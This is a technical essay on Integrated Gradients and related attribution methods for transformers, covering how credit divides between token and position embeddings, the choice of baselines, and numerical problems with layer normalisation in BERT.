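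This kind of counting works only if the tokens differ. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that if all tokens are identical, a causal model without positional encodings produces the same output at every position. The mask also favours some positions over others. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments on data where attending to particular positions was useful. Models with sinusoidal or rotary encodings learned to favour both the beginning and the end of a sequence, but a model with only a causal mask learned to favour only the beginning. The mask therefore provides some information about order but does not fully replace an encoding.

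The causal mask remains a source of position information even when a model also has a positional encoding. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) studies models with rotary encodings, which are designed to give attention only the distances between tokens. It measures how much absolute-position information still reaches the attention heads, then removes the causal mask without retraining and measures again. The decrease is only an approximate measure of the mask's contribution, because removing the mask also changes everything else the model computes.

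A low attribution score for the position embeddings is weak evidence that a causal model ignores order. GPT-3, for example, has both learned position embeddings and a causal mask, and a score for $p_i$ doesn't include the mask's contribution. The models of Haviv and colleagues have no $p_i$ to score, yet shuffling their input makes their predictions much worse.

A high score can mislead as well. Suppose a model without a mask simply adds up its inputs,

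$$F = \sum_i c \cdot (w_i + p_i)$$

for some fixed vector $c$. Gradient times input gives each position embedding a score of $c \cdot p_i$, and so does IG with a baseline of zero. These scores can be as large as you like, and they are correct in the sense that removing $p_i$ would change the output by that amount. But the sum runs over the same tokens and the same places whichever token stands where, so no reordering of the sentence changes $F$ at all.

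## Dividing credit between a token and its position

The layers above receive only the sum $e_i = w_i + p_i$ of the token embedding $w_i$ and the position embedding $p_i$. Increasing one coordinate of $w_i$ by 0.01 therefore changes the output exactly as much as increasing the same coordinate of $p_i$ by 0.01.

In terms of gradients, the derivative of $e_i$ with respect to either part is the identity matrix, and the chain rule gives

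$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial p_i}$$

Saliency is the size of this gradient, so it gives a token and its position the same score in every model that adds their embeddings. This holds even if all the position embeddings are zero vectors, in which case the model's input contains no position information.

The equality holds for the token and positional vectors at a single position. The gradient with respect to a row of the token table is different when a word repeats, because it sums the gradients from every position where the word appears. In a model that ignores capitals, the row for "the" in "The doctors visited the lawyers" sums the gradients from two positions. The equality also depends on adding the two vectors. If a model concatenated them, each would have its own coordinates and its own gradient.

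Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients (IG) do give two different scores, because they multiply the gradient by something. When token and position move together from the baseline to the input, the scores are

$$\mathrm{IG}_w = (w_i - w_i')\cdot G_i, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_p = (p_i - p_i')\cdot G_i$$

The token and position scores use the same averaged gradient $G_i$, because the model receives the sum of the two embeddings at each point along the path. The scores differ only because the displacements $w_i - w_i'$ and $p_i - p_i'$ differ, but the direction of $G_i$ still affects the split. For example, if the displacements are (2, 0) for the token and (0, 1) for the position, an averaged gradient of (1, 0) gives all the credit to the token, and one of (0, 1) gives all of it to the position. If the two displacements were equal, the two scores would be equal whatever the later layers computed.

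### Zero by construction

Many baselines replace the words with a mask or padding token but keep the positions. Then $p_i' = p_i$, so the displacement is zero. The position score is therefore also zero, whether the model relies entirely on word order or ignores it.

The positions still affect the token scores, because the model receives the true $p_i$ at every step of the path. "Doctors" can therefore get different token scores as the second word and as the fifth, even though $w_i - w_i'$ is the same in both sentences. The token scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the sentence and its output for mask tokens in the same positions.

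A zero like this is sometimes desirable. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) suggest a baseline for explaining a model's rejection of a loan application. The applicant can finish high school but can't get younger, so the baseline uses the applicant's own age, which leaves all the credit to things the applicant can change. Because the zero for age follows from that choice of baseline, a lender accused of age discrimination couldn't use it as a defence.

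Nelson (2026), in *Beyond Attention*, works through the same derivation for a transformer that reads gut bacteria instead of words. The model represents a stool sample as 1,662 species. For each one it adds an embedding $S$ of the species' identity to an embedding $A$ of its abundance in the sample:

$$T = S + A$$

Species identity plays the part of position here, because the list of species is the same for every sample. Abundance plays the part of the token. Nelson's baseline keeps the species and sets its abundance to zero, so with $A_0$ for the embedding of zero abundance,

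$$T' = S + A_0, \qquad T - T' = A - A_0$$

The gradients with respect to $S$ and $A$ are identical, and the species score is zero by construction. Nelson states explicitly that a zero score does not mean the model ignores species identity. Two species with the same abundance have the same $A$ and therefore the same displacement, so any difference between their abundance scores must come from the averaged gradient, which depends on the species.

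Nelson trained the model to distinguish patients with inflammatory bowel disease from healthy people and compared this baseline with one that sets the whole vector $T'$ to zero. In preliminary runs, the completeness gaps were substantially smaller when the baseline kept the species. Nelson concludes that the path from this baseline is easier to integrate numerically, but gives no figures and leaves a systematic comparison to later work.

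This is weak evidence about word order. It comes from a single-author proof of concept, and the model has no position encoding because it treats a sample as an unordered collection. A completeness gap also measures only numerical error, not whether the scores are faithful. In raw units, the gap may be smaller simply because the output changes less between baseline and input.

Nelson also ranks species by the averaged gradient alone, to find species that are rare in a sample but that the model is very sensitive to. This ranking can't separate a word's credit from its position's, because both have the same averaged gradient.

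### Moving a constant between the two tables

If the baseline's position embeddings differ from the input's, the position scores can be nonzero. The displacement between baseline and input then depends on the values in the position table, which the model's behaviour does not determine. The argument for this is a short derivation, not a published result, so it is worth checking line by line.

Take any vector $c$, add it to every token embedding in the vocabulary, and subtract it from every position embedding:

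$$(w_i + c) + (p_i - c) = w_i + p_i$$

Every sentence produces the same sums as before, so every layer computes the same values and the model gives the same outputs. No test that runs the model on text could detect the change.

However, the scores can change a lot. For example, a token embedding $w = (2, 0)$ and a position embedding $p = (0, 1)$ might share an averaged gradient $G = (0.5, 0.5)$, with a zero vector as the baseline for each. The baselines sum to zero before and after the shift, so the path and $G$ stay the same.

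| $c$ | Token embedding | Position embedding | Token score | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (−2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (−2, 1) | 2.0 | −0.5 |

In the first row the word seems to matter twice as much as its position, and in the second row half as much. In the last row the position seems to count against the prediction. Yet the model behaves the same on every possible text in all four rows. In general, the shift moves $c \cdot G_i$ from the position's score to the token's, so if $G_i$ is nonzero, a suitable choice of $c$ gives any split of the total. Gradient times input has the same problem because it also measures each part from zero.

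The training loss depends on the embeddings only through their sums, so it is the same for every $c$. The $c$ that training settles on therefore has little to do with the task. The random starting values influence it, and so does weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, which favours embedding tables with small entries.

Language models often reuse the token embeddings to score candidate words at the output. Adding $c$ to every embedding then changes the scores of all candidates at a given position by the same amount, which cancels when the model turns the scores into probabilities. In models that use sines and cosines for positions, the position table is fixed, but a designer could subtract a constant from it and add that constant to the token embeddings without changing the model's behavior.

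### Baselines that cancel the shift

The problem disappears if both baselines come from the model's own tables. Let $w'$ be the embedding of the mask token and $p'$ the embedding of some other position. The shift now changes the baselines along with the input:

$$(w + c) - (w' + c) = w - w', \qquad (p - c) - (p' - c) = p - p'$$

The baseline sum $w' + p'$ also stays the same, so the path, $G$ and both scores are unchanged. The average of all the position embeddings works equally well as $p'$, because the shift subtracts $c$ from the average too.

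Mixing the two kinds of baseline is worse than using zero for both. With the mask token for $w'$ and a zero vector for $p'$, the baseline sum is $w'$ before the shift and $w' + c$ after it. The shift therefore moves the start of the path, which can change even the total of the scores.

BERT's inputs begin with a special classification token that normally appears nowhere else. Position 0 and this token therefore always occur together, so any vector could be subtracted from one embedding and added to the other without affecting a real input. This would change $p_i - p_0$ for every other position. A baseline that uses position 0 everywhere therefore removes the effect of the shift by $c$ but not of this second shift, even though $p_0$ comes from the model's own table.

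A baseline must at least give the same attributions before and after the shift. Two baselines that do so can still divide credit differently between a token and its position, and the choice between them depends on what each one represents as absent.

### Whether this breaks an axiom

Strictly speaking, the shift doesn't violate implementation invariance, because the axiom concerns input vectors rather than text. The models before and after the shift are the same function of two vectors, $F(w + p)$. The shift changes which vectors represent "doctors" and place 1, and the axiom allows different vectors to get different scores.

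But people give a model text, and the two models are equivalent as functions of text, yet their scores differ with zero baselines. The case also fits the reason Sundararajan and colleagues give for the axiom. They point out that an architecture may have more degrees of freedom than it needs, so that two sets of parameters produce the same function. Here the vector $c$ is the spare degree of freedom. Training can end at either set of parameters, and they consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for such a reason.

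*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) surveys such changes, which leave a network's output the same on all data. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026), a paper about estimating uncertainty, notes that a quantity that changes under an exact symmetry is a property of the particular parameters, not of the function they compute. This applies to a position score computed from a zero baseline.

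### The input-shift test

The closest published relative of this argument concerns images. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant vector $m$ to every input of a network and adjusted the biases of its first layer to compensate. With $u$ for the weights of a first-layer neuron and $b$ for its bias,

$$u \cdot (x + m) + (b - u \cdot m) = u \cdot x + b$$

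The two networks have the same weights, activations and outputs. Kindermans and colleagues call a method input invariant if it also gives both networks the same attributions. In the transformer, the position embeddings play the same role as the bias, because they offset any constant added to the token embeddings.

They tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with three layers of 1,024 units and 98.3% accuracy. One version received pixels between 0 and 1, and the other received the same pixels minus 1. Plain gradients were identical for the two versions, but gradient times input and IG with a zero baseline differed. IG with a black image as baseline stayed the same, because they defined black as the lowest pixel value in the data, which also fell by 1.

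That success depended on the shift being uniform. When they added a picture of a checkered box instead, a baseline with the same value at every pixel could no longer match the shift, and the box appeared in the attributions. They then computed a shift that would make gradient times input show a hand-drawn cat for a chosen digit, limiting it to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat also appeared in the IG attributions with either baseline.

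The same trick should work on a sentence. BERT's base version has embeddings of 768 numbers and accepts at most 512 tokens, so the averaged gradients at the different places can be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. If they are, the equations $c \cdot G_i = t_i$ have a solution for any targets $t_i$. With zero baselines, a single $c$ could then produce any desired split between token and position at every place in a chosen sentence, without changing any output. Although a person can see that a cat doesn't belong on a digit, Kindermans and colleagues worry that nobody would notice the equivalent in a language model.

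The shift by $c$ differs from their test in two ways. With zero baselines for both token and position, it changes only how the total IG score is split between them. Their shift can also change the total with a zero baseline, because the zero vector is a different image to each network. Their shift also requires different input data, which a careful user would know about, while the shift by $c$ can't be seen in the text.

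A later survey, *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), reports that IG is not input invariant but omits the role of the baseline, which largely determines the result. Sundararajan and Najmi do not discuss the input invariance test, but one of their axioms answers it. Affine scale invariance requires that a feature's score not depend on its units or zero point, so a model that uses temperature should get the same attributions in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. IG satisfies this axiom as long as the baseline is converted in the same way as the input. A baseline of "0 degrees" in both versions would mean two different temperatures, and the scores would differ.

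On this view, IG fails the input-shift test only when the baseline isn't shifted along with the input. That seems right, and it also explains why attributions don't change under the shift by $c$ when the baselines come from the model's own embedding tables. But it doesn't help someone who uses zero vectors as the token and position baselines, because embeddings have no natural zero point that could be shifted with the input.

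Another axiom in the same paper, proportionality, shows how much the attributions depend on the zero baseline. When a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the axiom requires credit in proportion to the input values. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with $x_1 = 5$ and $x_2 = 1$. The output is 216, and IG gives 180 to the first input and 36 to the second, a ratio of 5 to 1. This is sensible for quantities that people can count, such as shares of a cost. But if the 5 is a token embedding and the 1 is a position embedding, a shift of $c = -4$ turns them into 1 and 5 and swaps their scores.

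### One joint path or two separate ones

All the scores so far come from a joint path, on which tokens and positions move from their baselines together. The alternative is to use two runs, one that moves the tokens from baseline to input while the positions keep their true values, and one that moves the positions while the tokens keep theirs. The gradients with respect to $w_i$ and $p_i$ are still equal at every point, but the two runs pass through different points, so the average gradients can differ.

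The cube shows how far apart the results can be. Take $F = (w + p)^3$ with $w = 5$, $p = 1$ and zero baselines:

| Procedure | Token score | Position score | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint path | 180 | 36 | 216 |
| Separate runs, the other part at its true value | 215 | 91 | 306 |
| Separate runs, the other part at its baseline | 125 | 1 | 126 |
| Average of the two kinds of separate run | 170 | 46 | 216 |

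When only one part moves, completeness assigns it the entire change in output. The token score in the second row is $6^3 - 1^3 = 215$, and the position score is $6^3 - 5^3 = 91$. These add up to 306, although the output is 216. The last row, the Shapley value for two players, restores the correct sum by averaging over both orders in which the parts can move. Sundararajan and Najmi report this value for the same example but find IG's 180 and 36 "a bit more principled". The shift by $c$ shows that their reason doesn't apply to embeddings.

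For a whole sequence, write $F(w, p)$ for the output with tokens $w$ and positions $p$. By completeness, the sum from the separate runs, each with the other part at its true value, exceeds the sum from the joint path by

$$F(w,p) - F(w',p) - F(w,p') + F(w',p')$$

This quantity measures how much the effect of replacing the tokens depends on their positions, which is called their interaction. In the cube example it is $216 - 1 - 125 + 0 = 90$. It is zero if tokens and positions contribute to the output independently, but a model with that property and no causal mask can't respond to word order at all. The two procedures should therefore disagree in just the cases where someone would want to ask about word order.

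Both procedures are valid. The separate position run measures what happens when these words lose their positions, which is a fairly natural way to study order. Its scores are not shares of a common total, so they should not be added to the token scores or converted to percentages. The joint path produces shares of one total, but how it divides the interaction between token and position depends on the displacements.

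A similar choice arises in dividing credit between words. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes Sequential IG, which scores each word using a baseline that replaces only that word with the mask token. Each score equals the drop in output from masking that word alone. For the same reason as above, these drops don't have to add up to the effect of masking the whole sentence.

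*Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial for the attribution library Captum, which Nelson also used, applies the joint path to BERT's position embeddings. The model answers the question "What is important to us?" from the text "It is important to us to include, empower and support humans of all kinds." The first run keeps the true positions and gives one score per token. The second run separately scores the word embeddings, the position embeddings, and the token-type embeddings, which mark whether a token belongs to the question or the text. It uses position 0 as the position baseline for every token.

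For the end of the answer, the word "kinds" gets 0.49 for its word embedding and 0.85 for its position embedding. The code divides each set of scores by that set's own Euclidean length before printing them, so the two numbers are in different units and can't show whether the position mattered more. The printed token-type scores are unusable too, because a bug in the code makes that column repeat the values from the word column. The raw scores, which the printed tables omit, would at least be in the same units, because on a joint path all three sets together add up to the change in output.

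## What each baseline treats as absent

The meaning of an Integrated Gradients (IG) score depends on what the baseline leaves out. Sundararajan and colleagues motivate baselines by analogy with how people blame something for an outcome, which is by imagining the same situation without it. For a word in a sentence, "without it" could mean that the word is missing, hidden, replaced by a different word or moved to another place. Each option gives the model a different input, so choosing a baseline means deciding what counts as absent.

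### The argument for an all-zero baseline

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline in which every embedding is a vector of zeros. They want the output at the baseline to be near zero, so that the scores nearly add up to the output, and the baseline to carry no signal, so that the scores reflect only the input. They also observe that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, which makes the zero vector the limiting case of an unimportant word. They concede that no text produces this vector, whereas a black image is a valid input to an image model.

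"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" used the zero baseline on a question classifier and an LSTM translation system. Neither was a transformer, and all three parts of the argument are weaker for transformers.

A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the output can't be near zero for every class. Suppose an all-zero input gets 0.3 for "positive" and 0.7 for "negative", and a film review gets 0.9 and 0.1. The review's attribution scores then add up to the differences, 0.6 for "positive" and −0.6 for "negative". An even split at the baseline would be neutral, but training never involves an all-zero input, so nothing trains the model to give an even split there.

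The no-signal condition is meant to exclude baselines that have the right output but still contain signal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a microscope picture with tiny changes that bring its score for "elephant" to zero. Attributions measured from that picture would partly reflect the changes. But a zero vector can carry as much signal as any word, because the shift by $c$, which moves a constant between the token and position tables, can turn any word's embedding into the zero vector without changing the model's behaviour. If $c$ is minus the embedding of "terrible", a baseline with zero token embeddings and the true positions is the text "terrible terrible terrible".

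The same shift changes the length of every token embedding, so length alone can't measure importance. Using length this way makes more sense for a model that only adds up its word vectors, where a penalty on large weights would shrink the vectors of words that don't help. BERT's layer normalisation rescales each sum $e_i = w_i + p_i$ to a standard size before the first attention layer, so a short $e_i$ has about as much influence as a long one.

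*Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied IG with a zero baseline to the token embeddings of a large language model, to explain the model's score for a word such as "liberal" or "conservative", and concluded that IG performs poorly for such models. It suggests this is because the points between baseline and input are unlike anything in the training data. But the zero vector is also unlike the training data, so the comparison can't show whether the poor results come from the intermediate points or from the baseline itself.

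### Padding, unknown and average tokens

A common alternative is to replace each word with a special token. Padding tokens, for example, bring short texts up to the length of longer ones so that a model can process them together. In *AD-KD*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained small models to reproduce the IG scores of a larger BERT. They used padding tokens as the baseline because these "usually have no influence on the model prediction".

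That is true in normal use, but only because an attention mask hides the padding from the other tokens. In a baseline, padding replaces the words, and the mask is usually open at those positions. Captum's BERT tutorial, for example, opens it at every position. The model then attends to vectors it never had to use in training, so Wu and colleagues' reason no longer applies. Closing the mask wouldn't help, because the other tokens then couldn't attend to those positions anywhere along the path, and the words would get almost no attribution.

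Padding and zero baselines can also be the same. Hugging Face's BERT code marks the padding row of the token table so that training doesn't update it, and if the row starts at zero, it stays at zero. Users can get a padding baseline by accident, because padding is token 0 in BERT's vocabulary and some software defaults to a baseline of 0.

The unknown token stands for text that the vocabulary can't represent, so it marks a word as present but unidentified. Tokenizers split most unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, so the unknown token is rare and its embedding gets little training.

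The mean of all token embeddings has a clear advantage over zero because it moves with the words under the shift by $c$. But no text produces it, and it gives a rare word piece as much weight as "the". *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that mean and zero baselines can both introduce artificial signals, like uniform grey or black dots in an image. It uses a mask token instead, for example to hide "green" in "He is a green hand". The paper claims that this removes the word's meaning without creating an unfamiliar input.

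### Mask tokens

Whether that claim is right depends on how the model was trained. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) argues that a mask token means "no information at this position" only in a model that has learned to treat it that way. The paper defines an attribution as faithful if its scores predict what happens when someone changes the input (agreement) and those changes are of a kind that occurred in training (validity).

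Madsen and colleagues' model, Steerling-8B, is a masked diffusion language model. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from a few to nearly all, and the model learns to restore them. Replacing a word with the mask token therefore produces an input like those used in training, and Madsen and colleagues use the mask embedding as their IG baseline.

*Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (2026) takes the same approach at the hidden layers of a diffusion language model. Its baseline is what the layer computes when the whole prompt is masked, so the sign of a prompt token's score shows whether the token pushes the model towards its output (positive) or away from it (negative).

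Even for these models, a fully masked prompt can be rare in training. Madsen and colleagues drew the masking rate between 5% and 95% in their scaling experiments. At the highest rate, a 100-token prompt would be fully masked only 0.6% of the time. They also describe the whole path from mask to word as in-distribution, but training covers only the two endpoints.

BERT is a harder case because its pretraining hid about 15% of the tokens, so it learned to interpret a mask among real words but not a text made entirely of masks. Fine-tuning for a task such as sentiment analysis normally uses no masks. Madsen and colleagues point to earlier work that added masking during fine-tuning, which would make the baseline similar to inputs the classifier was trained on.

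A standard autoregressive language model predicts each token from the earlier ones and is not trained with mask tokens. Madsen and colleagues conclude that these models have no natural baseline, since zero vectors and padding are equally outside what they were trained on. Adding a mask token to the vocabulary would not help unless the model were also trained on it. This also undermines the claim in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* that masking is free of artefacts, at least for models without that training.

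Other real text can also serve as the baseline, and it works rather well for questions about word order. If "The lawyers visited the doctors" is the baseline for "The doctors visited the lawyers", both sentences are valid inputs in any model. By completeness, the scores add up to exactly the difference that swapping the nouns makes to the output. Although this total measures only the effect of word order, the position embeddings get a score of zero because they are the same in both sentences. All of the attribution goes to the token embeddings at the two places where the words differ.

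### A comparison on RoBERTa

*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* compared four token baselines on BERTAgent, a version of RoBERTa that rates how strongly a text expresses agency (a focus on setting and reaching goals). Each baseline kept the special tokens and replaced all other embeddings with either zeros, mask tokens, padding tokens or the mean embedding.

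The texts were 1,600 tweets about COVID-19, 1,500 sentences from film reviews, 1,335 sentences from stories about verbal aggression and 300 very short tweets. The number of steps was 300. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes after removing the highest-scoring words, so higher is better. Sufficiency measures how much it changes when only those words remain, so lower is better. The study reports these results as curves:

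| Baseline | Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Output at the baseline | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | joint best | lowest for most text lengths | slightly larger than for mask |
| Mask | worst | steady across lengths, but higher than zero | smallest |
| Padding | joint best | peaks in short texts, high in long ones | among the largest |
| Mean | joint best | same pattern as padding, but higher | among the largest |

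The study used the zero baseline, mainly because the model's output there was low. The padding and mean baselines gave lower outputs only for some texts of 10 to 20 tokens. All four baselines gave similar results on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, although the mask baseline was consistently worse and the difference was statistically significant.

The mask baseline had the smallest completeness gap but the worst faithfulness scores, so the size of the gap does not show which baseline is more faithful. Beyond 50 steps, the faithfulness scores (comprehensiveness and sufficiency) hardly changed, even though the completeness gap kept shrinking until about 300 steps.

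The poor result for the mask fits Madsen and colleagues' argument about training, though it might seem to count against them. RoBERTa learned to fill in masks during pretraining, whereas BERTAgent learned to rate ordinary text. The result may also depend on the tests, because a test that removes words favours scores that predict the effect of that kind of removal. The study covered only one model and one task, and it computed no position scores.

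### Averaging over many references

Another option is to avoid choosing a single baseline. Expected Gradients draws many baselines from a set of real inputs and averages the IG scores. Completeness then takes the form

$$\sum_i \mathrm{score}_i = F(e) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} F(e'_k)$$

where $e'_1, \dots, e'_N$ are the baselines. "Absent" now means "replaced by what is usually there", which depends on the set of inputs. Film reviews and legal contracts would give different scores for the same sentence.

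*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared IG and Expected Gradients at ranking a language model's attention heads and feed-forward layers. It measured how well the top-ranked components reproduce the model's behaviour, and higher scores are better. On a subject–verb agreement task, IG scored 1.25 and Expected Gradients 1.26. On a task that requires identifying an indirect object, they scored 1.46 and 1.50. The largest difference was on arithmetic with hours, where IG scored 0.91 and Expected Gradients 0.77.

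These rankings cover internal components, not words or positions, so they are only indirect evidence. The RoBERTa study also included GradientSHAP, which samples both baselines and points along the path. It did worse than IG but ran in about a tenth of the time, so it could have done worse because it computed fewer gradients rather than because it sampled baselines.

### Baselines for position

If the baseline keeps every token at its true position, the position score is zero by construction. A nonzero score requires a baseline that replaces the position embeddings with something else, and an obvious choice is the same vector at every position.

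In an encoder without a causal mask, any constant vector removes word order completely because every token gets the same addition, but the choice of constant still matters.

Suppose each $e_i$ has two coordinates, one filled by the token embedding and one by the position embedding. The model multiplies the two coordinates at each place and adds the results. If the tokens are 3 and 1 and the positions are 1 and 2, the output is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 2 = 5$. In the opposite order it would be 7. With the tokens at their true values throughout, the position scores are:

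| Position baseline | Output at baseline | Position score, first token | Position score, second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Both at place 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both at place 2 | 8 | −3 | 0 | −3 |
| Both at the average, 1.5 | 6 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Average over both orders | 6 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 |

The first four baselines all give every token the same position vector, which removes the order, so swapping the tokens no longer changes the output. Yet the sum of the position scores ranges from −3 to 5 across these baselines, depending on which vector is used. The shared vector also puts every token at a particular place, and the scores include the effect of that place.

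The actual order gives an output of 5, which is 1 below the average of 6 over both orders. Only the last two rows have a sum of −1. They agree because this model is linear in the positions. In a real transformer, the output at the average position vector generally differs from the average output over all orders.

### Every token at place 0

Captum's BERT tutorial uses position 0 as the position baseline without explaining why. This baseline puts 25 tokens at position 0, but in real sequences that position holds only the classification token.

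Using $p_0$ as the baseline for every position also treats early and late words unequally. With the original transformer's 512-dimensional sine and cosine vectors, the distance from $p_0$ is about 3.7 at position 1, 12.8 at position 10 and 17 at position 100. Integrated Gradients multiplies the averaged gradient by this displacement, so later words tend to get larger position scores for reasons unrelated to the prediction. BERT's position embeddings are learned, so the distances will differ, but the classification token always gets a position score of zero.

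The tutorial computes the completeness gap for its first run, which gives one score per token, but not for the run that produces the position scores. Readers therefore can't tell whether the position scores are numerically accurate.

### Shuffled positions

A comment in Captum's code suggests a random permutation $\sigma$ of the positions instead, so that token $i$ starts from $p_{\sigma(i)}$. In an encoder without a causal mask, this baseline is a valid input because its vectors are the ones the same words would produce in a different order.

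The suggested call permutes every position, but in BERT the special tokens need to stay where they are. In a task with two texts, such as a question and a passage, the shuffle also has to stay within each text, because the token-type embeddings indicate which text a token belongs to.

In GPT-2 and other models with a causal mask, permuting the position embeddings isn't equivalent to any reordering of the sentence, because the mask still follows the original order and conflicts with the permuted embeddings. A valid baseline has to move the words themselves, and Integrated Gradients then attributes the difference to the token embeddings, as it did with the swapped nouns.

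A single shuffle measures the actual order against one arbitrary alternative. Averaging over all shuffles gives the position score

$$\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} \big(p_i - p_{\sigma(i)}\big)\cdot G_i^{\sigma}$$

where $G_i^{\sigma}$ is the averaged gradient on the path that starts from the shuffle $\sigma$. If the tokens keep their true values, the position scores add up to

$$F(w,p) - \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\sigma} F(w, p_\sigma)$$

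This is the output for the actual order minus the average output over all orders, which is a reasonable definition of how much word order mattered. Lu and Datta do something similar when they remove order features by shuffling.

An exact calculation for a sentence of eight tokens covers $8! = 40{,}320$ orders, which at 1,000 steps each takes about 40 million gradients. Sampling 200 random orders with 300 steps each takes only 60,000 gradients, and the standard error of each score is then about a fourteenth of the standard deviation across orders. Alternatively, drawing a new order and a random point on its path for every gradient spreads the same computation over more orders.

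The following table compares the options for an encoder without a causal mask, with the tokens at their true values.

| Position baseline | What it removes | Can a real sequence produce it? | What the position score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positions | Nothing | Yes | Nothing, because it is always zero |
| Zero vectors | Order and place | No | Displacement from an arbitrary point, which changes with $c$ |
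| Every token at place 0 | Order | No | The effect of moving each token from place 0 to its own place |
| Average position vector | Order | No | The effect of moving each token from an average that is no actual place |
| One shuffle | The actual order, in favour of another | Yes, if special tokens stay in place | This order compared with that one |
| Average over shuffles | Order, on average | Yes, for each shuffle | This order compared with a random one |

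If the tokens also move to a baseline, the endpoint is valid only if the token and position baselines are both valid. For example, shuffling the positions doesn't make a zero token embedding valid.

### A zero baseline before layer normalisation

Setting the token and position embeddings to zero together causes a further problem in BERT, and this one is numerical. The code from Hugging Face adds the embeddings and then applies layer normalisation. BERT's sum also includes a token-type embedding, which here counts as part of $w_i$. With $\mu$ for the mean of the coordinates of $e$, and $s$ for their standard deviation,

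$$\mathrm{LN}(e) = \gamma \odot \frac{e - \mu}{\sqrt{s^2 + \varepsilon}} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the path from a joint zero baseline, the input at each place is $\alpha e_i$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. Scaling a vector by $\alpha$ also scales its mean and its standard deviation by $\alpha$, so

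$$\mathrm{LN}(\alpha e) = \beta + r(\alpha)\, \gamma \odot \frac{e - \mu}{s}, \qquad r(\alpha) = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + \varepsilon/s^2}}$$

The path affects the rest of the model only through $r(\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0$, every position in the sequence has the same vector $\beta$, which contains no word or position information. Once $\alpha$ is much larger than $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/s$, $r(\alpha)$ is practically 1 and the rest of the model receives the full input.

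BERT's $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-12}$. If $s$ is 0.05, a plausible size for its embedding sums, then $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/s$ is 0.00002, and $r(\alpha)$ reaches 0.99 by $\alpha = 0.00014$. With 300 steps, the first gradient is at $\alpha = 0.0033$, where $r(\alpha)$ is already 0.99998. All 300 gradients therefore come from the part of the path where $r(\alpha)$ has almost stopped changing.

The completeness gap reveals this at once. If the output changes in proportion to $r(\alpha)$, the computed scores add up to the following shares of the true change:

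| Steps | Share found, $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ | Share found, $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | less than 0.001% | 61% |
| 300 | 0.004% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 99% |
| 50,000 | 51% | nearly 100% |
| 500,000 | 95% | nearly 100% |

The second column shows the effect of a constant that most users never look at. RoBERTa sets it to $10^{-5}$, and the usual 300 steps would be adequate at that value. With BERT's value, reaching the 5% accuracy that Sundararajan and colleagues consider enough would take about half a million steps.

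Someone who ignores the gap will still get scores that look normal. Beyond the very start of the path, rescaling $e_i$ by a positive factor doesn't change the output, so the gradient has no component along $e_i$:

$$e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i} \approx 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_i \cdot G_i \approx -\,p_i \cdot G_i$$

The position score at each place is therefore the token score with its sign reversed. The gradient at $\alpha e$ is $1/\alpha$ times the gradient at $e$, so averaging over $m$ steps multiplies the gradient at the actual input by $1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1m$, which is about 6.3 for 300 steps and 7.5 for 1,000. The computed IG scores are gradient times input, multiplied by a factor that keeps growing with the number of steps.

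Using enough integration steps would correct the sum of the scores, but not how it is divided between tokens and positions. After the first 0.00014 of the path, the exact integral still gives each token nearly nine times its gradient-times-input score and each position the same amount with the opposite sign. These amounts cancel in the total, so they can't be detected from the completeness gap.

The problem arises only when the whole sum of embeddings starts at zero. A baseline that zeroes the token embeddings but keeps the true positions avoids it, because the path starts from $p_i$. Captum's baseline, which puts padding tokens at position 0, also avoids it. Applying the zero baseline after the normalisation works too, but by then the token and its position have been combined into a single vector.

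Each layer of GPT-2 instead normalises a copy of the incoming vector, computes an update from that copy and adds the update to the original, unnormalised vector. Scaling the input by $\alpha$ hardly changes the first update, but it does scale the vector to which that update is added, so the relative size of the two changes with $\alpha$.

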